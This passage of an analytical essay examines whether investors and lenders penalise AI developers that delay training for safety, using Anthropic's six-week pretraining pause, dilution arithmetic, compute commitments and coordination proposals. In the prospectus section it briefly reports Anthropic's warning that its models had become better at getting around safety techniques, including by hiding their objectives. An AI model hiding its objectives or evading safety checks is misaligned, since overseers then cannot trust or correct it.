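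Nine months after giving up the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run. The company is evidently willing to pause when it chooses, but doesn't want to be required to. Investors might share that preference, because managers with discretion can consider the state of the race and the company's finances. That discretion also makes a voluntary pause a less useful safeguard than a binding one, since managers could decide against pausing for competitive or financial reasons.

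### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic had to explain in its prospectus how safety could affect its business. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in the roughly 300-page filing, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment might decline. Investors who read these warnings had reason to expect delays.

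Mowshowitz nevertheless finds that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down both the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that reading is right, managers thought investors would prefer less caution. They may have been wrong, as the reaction on 30 November suggests, but the belief still influenced what they were willing to promise.

Anthropic's decision on principle in its dispute with the US government clearly harmed the company. After Anthropic refused in February to permit every lawful use of its models, the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with the company and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, the company warned of "significant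 reputational harm" however the case ends.

Anthropic raised its two largest sums, in May and November, during the dispute. Investors could therefore accept a costly refusal by a company whose sales were growing quickly. The dispute had little to do with rank, since Anthropic gave up a customer but did not slow its research, so it is better evidence of how investors react to forgone revenue than of how they react to delay.

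### What the founders' votes protect

Ordinary shareholders who disliked a delay could do little to stop it, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of the board. The company says the trustees have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and are financially disinterested, so they should have nothing to gain from a higher share price.

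The trust is weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it seems designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could also abolish the trust, according to a paper described in Fortune (2026). The paper still favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. Employees have safety concerns, but many of them also own shares.

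These arrangements protect managers from being replaced, but they do not oblige anyone to buy the next batch of shares. Suppose Anthropic wanted to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion before the new money. It would have to sell 6.3% of the enlarged company. If a delay had lowered the valuation by 20%, to $1.2 trillion, it would have to sell 7.7%. The founders would keep control in both cases, but their percentage stakes and those of other existing shareholders would shrink more at the lower valuation.

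A company this valuable can bear selling an extra 1.4% of itself for a delay that its managers believe in. But a developer worth $50 billion before the new money would have to sell 67% of itself to raise the same $100 billion, or 71% after a 20% fall in its value. It would probably find no buyers, in which case strong voting rights would not help it.

Investors can also use their money to change a developer's structure. In 2025, SoftBank made half of its investment in OpenAI depend on the company's restructuring. If OpenAI's structure prevented it from going public at a reasonable valuation, an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement that resulted from the restructuring. Anthropic's founders are safer from such pressure while they have plenty of cash, but their position would weaken if they needed a large sum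 quickly.

### Whether coordination removes the penalty

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei argues that slowing down together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

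If every developer waits six weeks, none of them loses rank. Even the possibility of coordination helps. If investors see an even chance that rivals will match a six-week delay, the developer's expected lag is three weeks, and its expected loss of funding in the simple model would fall from 7.5% to about 3.8%.

A coordinated delay would still cost all developers money, because their new revenue would arrive later while payments for compute fell due as before. Investors who could no longer gain by moving from one developer to another might move some of their money out of AI. The delay could therefore make capital harder to raise even if relative valuations did not change.

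Each company would also do best if it broke the agreement while the others kept it. Amodei treats the embedded evaluators as the key step because they could check whether companies were complying. By the second essay, the plan included legislation, with mandatory testing and a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic's own trial is far shorter, at 14 days, as one would expect when it alone bears the disadvantage of waiting.

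Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Amodei has an interest in both claims, because a company that already leads would benefit from rules that hold everyone at the same pace.

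American rules would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are at most six to 12 months behind in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Chinese developers raise little of their money from the investors who fund Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would threaten American funding rounds less than a domestic rival would. But they could still take customers from American developers, and investors would notice the lost revenue.

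## Whether costlier capital slows compute purchases and model progress

A lower valuation slows a developer only if the developer buys less compute and ends up with a worse model. Anthropic's November delay couldn't show whether that happens, because the company had already received the proceeds of its listing.

### From an investor's dollar to a better model

New money passes through several stages before it improves a model. The times below are rough, because contracts and building schedules vary widely.

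| Stage | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the money | Two to three months | OpenAI began talks in September 2026 and received its first $11 billion on 6 November |
| Signing for compute | Weeks to a year | The press reported Nvidia's guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in July 2026, and Nvidia signed in August |
| Construction and delivery | None for chips already in place, up to three years for a new site | Thinking Machines announced a deal with Nvidia in March 2026 for systems due from early 2027 |
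| Training | Three to six months | Larch, the invented developer, planned a run from January to May |
| Testing and release | One to seven months | OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March |

A developer that rents existing chips could turn new money into a released model in about seven months, while one that has to wait for a new data centre may need three years or more.

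In the simple model of the loop, a smaller round reduces compute before the next round, six months later. That fits a developer that rents compute at short notice. A developer paying for a new site will hold several more rounds before the chips are due, and it can make up the shortfall in any of them. A weak round in June 2026 might then affect only the models of 2029, and by then investors may have changed their minds about who leads. The harm comes sooner if a supplier hears about the weak round and gives the site to another customer.

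### When a lower price matters

OpenAI's autumn round shows how little the share price can matter to a very valuable company. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI must issue new shares equal to 1.60% of its existing shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 1.43% at $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI was worth $1.4 trillion, selling at the lower valuation cost its existing owners about $2.4 billion. But the company receives $20 billion either way and can buy the same number of chips.

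The cut in the round's target from $30 billion to $20 billion is more serious. *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*, a Chinese article by 李 on Nvidia's plans for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, gives Nvidia's estimate that each generation of equipment there will contain about 1.5 million GPUs (the chips used for AI) and bring in $150–200 billion. That is $100,000–133,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment, so the missing $10 billion would buy 75,000 to 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI could still find the money elsewhere, for example by drawing on its bank credit line.

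Conditions on funding can limit compute purchases even more than costlier capital does. OpenAI can't spend Amazon's conditional $35 billion on chips until it goes public or reaches the agreed technological milestone, regardless of the share price Amazon agreed to.

A young developer is less able to absorb a cut in its share price. Suppose Alder, another invented company, is worth $10 billion before fundraising and wants to raise $2 billion, a fifth of that value.

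| | OpenAI raises $20 billion | Alder raises $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution at the original price | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Dilution after an 11% price cut | 1.6% | 18.3% |
| Dilution after the price halves | 2.8% | 28.6% |

An 11% cut, the same size as the cut in OpenAI's target valuation, reduces the stake of Alder's owners by about ten times as many percentage points as it reduces the stake of OpenAI's. The difference grows with repeated fundraising. After three rounds like this, the original owners would keep 58% of Alder at the original price but only 36% at half that price.

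If Alder's founders refuse to sell more than the planned sixth of the company, halving the share price also halves the round to $1 billion. A model that needs the whole cluster might then be delayed by a year.

### Compute commitments and cash

Anthropic's compute commitments are far larger than any one of its funding rounds. Mowshowitz puts the commitments in the October prospectus at roughly $800 billion, when the company had $131 billion on hand, about 16% of that amount. Kahn calculates that it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft alone.

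In the short run, such contracts protect a developer's chip supply from a drop in its valuation, because the supplier has already agreed to provide the chips. The longer-term effect depends on how quickly the developer uses up its cash. Larch has annual revenue of $5 billion and owes $6 billion a year for compute. Suppose its other costs are $2 billion a year, so it spends $3 billion a year more than it brings in.

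| | Larch raises $10 billion | Larch raises $4.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at $5 billion | Cash lasts 40 months | Cash lasts 18 months |
| Revenue falls to $4 billion | Cash lasts 30 months | Cash lasts 13 months |

Larch gets the same compute for the first year in all four cases. A developer without commitments would probably cut its spending right after a disappointing round and fall behind sooner, but it could also shrink to a size its revenue supports. Larch can't shrink, so a lag long enough to drive away customers could bankrupt it. Long commitments therefore weaken the loop when a delay lasts a few weeks, but make a lag of a year or two more dangerous.

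Larch could escape by renting out its unused chips, as SpaceX did with much of its Colossus data centre, which it rented to Anthropic. That works if Larch is the only developer in trouble. In an industry-wide slump, few developers would want more chips, and Larch would have to accept a low rent.

Anthropic can move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD according to price and performance. But EconoTimes reports that most of Anthropic's computing capacity in the first nine months of 2026 came from a handful of suppliers on long-term contracts. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue over those months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft therefore supply Anthropic's compute and help sell its models.

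Google and Microsoft were also among the seven chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing, more than a fifth of the money the listing raised. Part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier promise to invest, so not all of this was new support. Each company committed separately, so if one had failed to pay, the others would not have had to cover its share.

### Nvidia's smaller guarantee for OpenAI

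OpenAI's Ohio campus shows how a supplier can limit a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to the developer's models. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is to build the campus and rent it to OpenAI. In July 2026, the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee up to $250 billion in funding. On 14 August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the guarantee had fallen below $120 billion because Nvidia's investors were worried about the risk, according to a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee* (2026). 龙 writes in *英伟达悄然缩减OpenAI数据中心担保规模，从2500亿美元降至1200亿美元以下* that Nvidia's shares had dropped 5% on the day the $250 billion plan became public.

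Nvidia signed the guarantee three days after the *Journal*'s report and capped it at $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia guaranteed the value of the completed data centres, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

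The cut looks less severe per gigawatt of computing capacity. The final guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option on another 3.75. If the original $250 billion was for the whole site, the guarantee fell from about $31 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt, or 21%. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease and the first phase could go ahead, but a lack of support could stop it from getting compute in the second phase, which is not guaranteed.

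The pressure came from Nvidia's shareholders, and would probably have been similar if OpenAI had been further ahead. OpenAI was growing quickly that summer and opinion about its models was improving, so investors were not punishing it for falling behind. A developer can therefore lose access to compute because its supplier's share price has fallen.

A supplier's promise does not always lead to compute, either. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a memorandum under which Nvidia would provide up to $100 billion and OpenAI would get at least ten gigawatts of capacity. The plan stalled after some Nvidia executives had doubts, according to 凤凰网's *突然大幅下调，英伟达紧急行动，2500亿→1200亿，AI叙事要变？* (2026). Nvidia later invested $30 billion in OpenAI. A developer that hired staff and planned training runs around the first announcement would have had to change its plans even if its own valuation had not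 fallen.

### What lenders charge

Nvidia offered its guarantee because some frontier developers' need for compute had outgrown what their finances and credit history could support, 李 reports. The guarantee lets a lender rely partly on Nvidia's ability to pay instead of OpenAI's. Some private lenders are wary of lending to OpenAI directly, according to 凤凰网, and a credit executive said investors no longer rush into deals in which Nvidia supports its own customers. This wariness may reflect OpenAI's losses more than the rank of its models.

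A lender that sees more risk can refuse the loan or demand a wider credit spread (the extra interest over a very safe loan). Suppose a landlord building for Larch borrows for the building over 20 years and for the chips over five. If the interest rate rises from 7% to 9%, the yearly repayments increase by 16% on the building loan but only 5% on the chip loan, because most of each chip payment repays the amount borrowed. If chips make up three quarters of the cost, Larch would get about 6% less compute for the same yearly budget, whereas it would lose the whole data centre if the lender refused the loan.

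A lender can also write a penalty rate into the contract. The penalty rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom would add about $1.7 billion of interest in the first year if it applied to the full $42 billion. It applies only while Anthropic is in breach of the contract, so falling behind on a benchmark would not trigger it.

Spreads on guaranteed debt are a poor measure of a developer's perceived rank because they also depend on the guarantor and the value of the building. Researchers could learn more by comparing unguaranteed loans for two similar data centres, one leased to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic. If OpenAI's became more expensive to finance after a successful Claude launch and Anthropic's became cheaper, lenders would be responding to rank. If financing costs rose for both, general worries about AI would be the more likely explanation.

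Developers may come to depend less on their own credit. In August, Nvidia and six financial firms, among them Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, launched platforms meant to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Lenders would still care whether whoever rents the infrastructure could pay, but readily available money would let more developers buy chips despite a weak funding round.

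### How much a loss of compute slows progress

Even a developer that has to cut its compute may fall only slightly behind. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more out of the same compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. That is at most ten times what Anthropic planned for a single model in its 2023 pitch deck, although its spending has grown by a much larger factor.

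Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, but developers can apply it to models they already have.

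Better data can help too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public data and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed compute budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Public data is equally available to developers with little money. But the experiments used no more than 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and the large developers also have private data.

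Compute is still important. Sam Altman considers it the main bottleneck, according to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. His example is that OpenAI's checks before a training run now use as much compute as training a whole model took 18 months earlier. Altman has to persuade investors to pay for that compute, but Kaplan, writing at a company that trains its models relatively cheaply, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

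Some methods also work better at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a small computing budget could copy the leader's design exactly and gain much less from it.

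Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a rough way to estimate the effect of losing research compute. They propose limiting the share of compute that developers use for research on making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research. They estimate that limiting this share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

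Reducing 64% to 15% removes 77% of the compute for that research. If the explosion would otherwise have come two years after the limit began, it would now take three, so research would progress a third more slowly. If it would otherwise have taken one year, progress would slow by half. Scaling these results up to a complete loss of compute implies a slowdown of 43% to 65%. If k is the number of months a developer would fall behind with no compute between one round and the next, then k is 2.6 to 3.9 when rounds are six months apart. A 10% cut in compute over those six months would set the developer back about 8 to 12 days.

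A small cut in compute may slow progress less than the estimate suggests, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Larsen and Dean also forecast a future in which AI does much of the research, and their limit would apply to every company, so their estimate is only a guide to what would happen to one developer today.

### Why the six-week delay may cost only a few days

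Anthropic kept its chips and staff when it postponed pretraining, so it lost much less than it would have in a six-week shutdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from a computer model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

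A six-week delay can set Anthropic back so little because research continues. Staff can test ideas on the chips the training run would have used, then apply any improvements to the run when it starts. They can also improve existing models through reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of safety limits based on pretraining loss.

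The main loss from a delay is that the new model starts helping with research later. If the model would make the company's research 6% faster, a 42-day wait sets that research back by 42 × 0.06 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is an assumption, but the example shows how a long delay can have a small effect. If the model would make research twice as fast, the same wait would set it back by the full six weeks.

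The result also depends on whether the delay is repeated. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping to Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A shorter wait can thus set progress back more than the six-week delay if the company repeats it for every generation.

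These estimates leave out Anthropic's transfer of researchers to safety work, which a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, lists among its other costly actions. The transfer could slow Anthropic's progress more than postponing one training run. The estimates also concern dangerous capabilities rather than sales, so customers may still wait six weeks longer for the new model, and investors may take the full delay into account.

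### The loop gain for a rich leader and a young challenger

The ranges below for the three parts of the loop gain, g = v × s × k, are judgements, not measurements.

| | Cash-rich leader | Young challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lost per month of lag (v) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Share of compute that depends on new funding (s) | 0 to 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Months behind with no compute between rounds (k) | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
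| Loop gain (g), lowest to highest | 0 to 0.04 | 0.14 to 1.6 |
| Loop gain at the middle of each range | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The leader resembles Anthropic after its listing. It can raise the same amount of money at a lower share price, so v is small, and customers pay for most of its compute. The challenger has little or no revenue, and its founders can't sell much more of the company to make up for a lower price. It also raises money about once a year instead of every six months, which doubles k.

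The challenger's v is the least certain value. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines attracted investors without a leading model, so a company with famous founders could have a v close to zero and a very weak feedback loop. But investors who bought shares because they expected a breakthrough might leave quickly if a rival made it first.

In the simpler version of the loop, the effect of each smaller round lasts only until the next. If both developers fall 1.5 months behind under this version, the middle values keep the leader's lag at about 1.5 months, while the challenger's grows to 4.1 months. At the top of the ranges, the leader's lag grows by less than two days, to 1.56 months, while the challenger's reaches 9.5 months, at which point the challenger has no outside money left.

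A leader can become more like a challenger. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing while its compute spending kept rising, s might increase to 0.5. With v at 0.15 and k at 4, its loop gain would then be 0.3, and a lag of 1.5 months would grow to 2.1 months.

The AI Futures estimate complicates the comparison, because a six-week delay need not put a developer six weeks behind in capability. Suppose a similar delay sets the challenger back only two and a half days, though it might be more because a small company has fewer other projects to continue with. If investors understand this, the challenger's next round will be only slightly smaller, and with a loop gain of 0.64 the lost compute will set it back another day and a half. If they go by the launch date and treat it as six weeks behind, the smaller round will set it back about four more weeks, more than ten times the initial setback.
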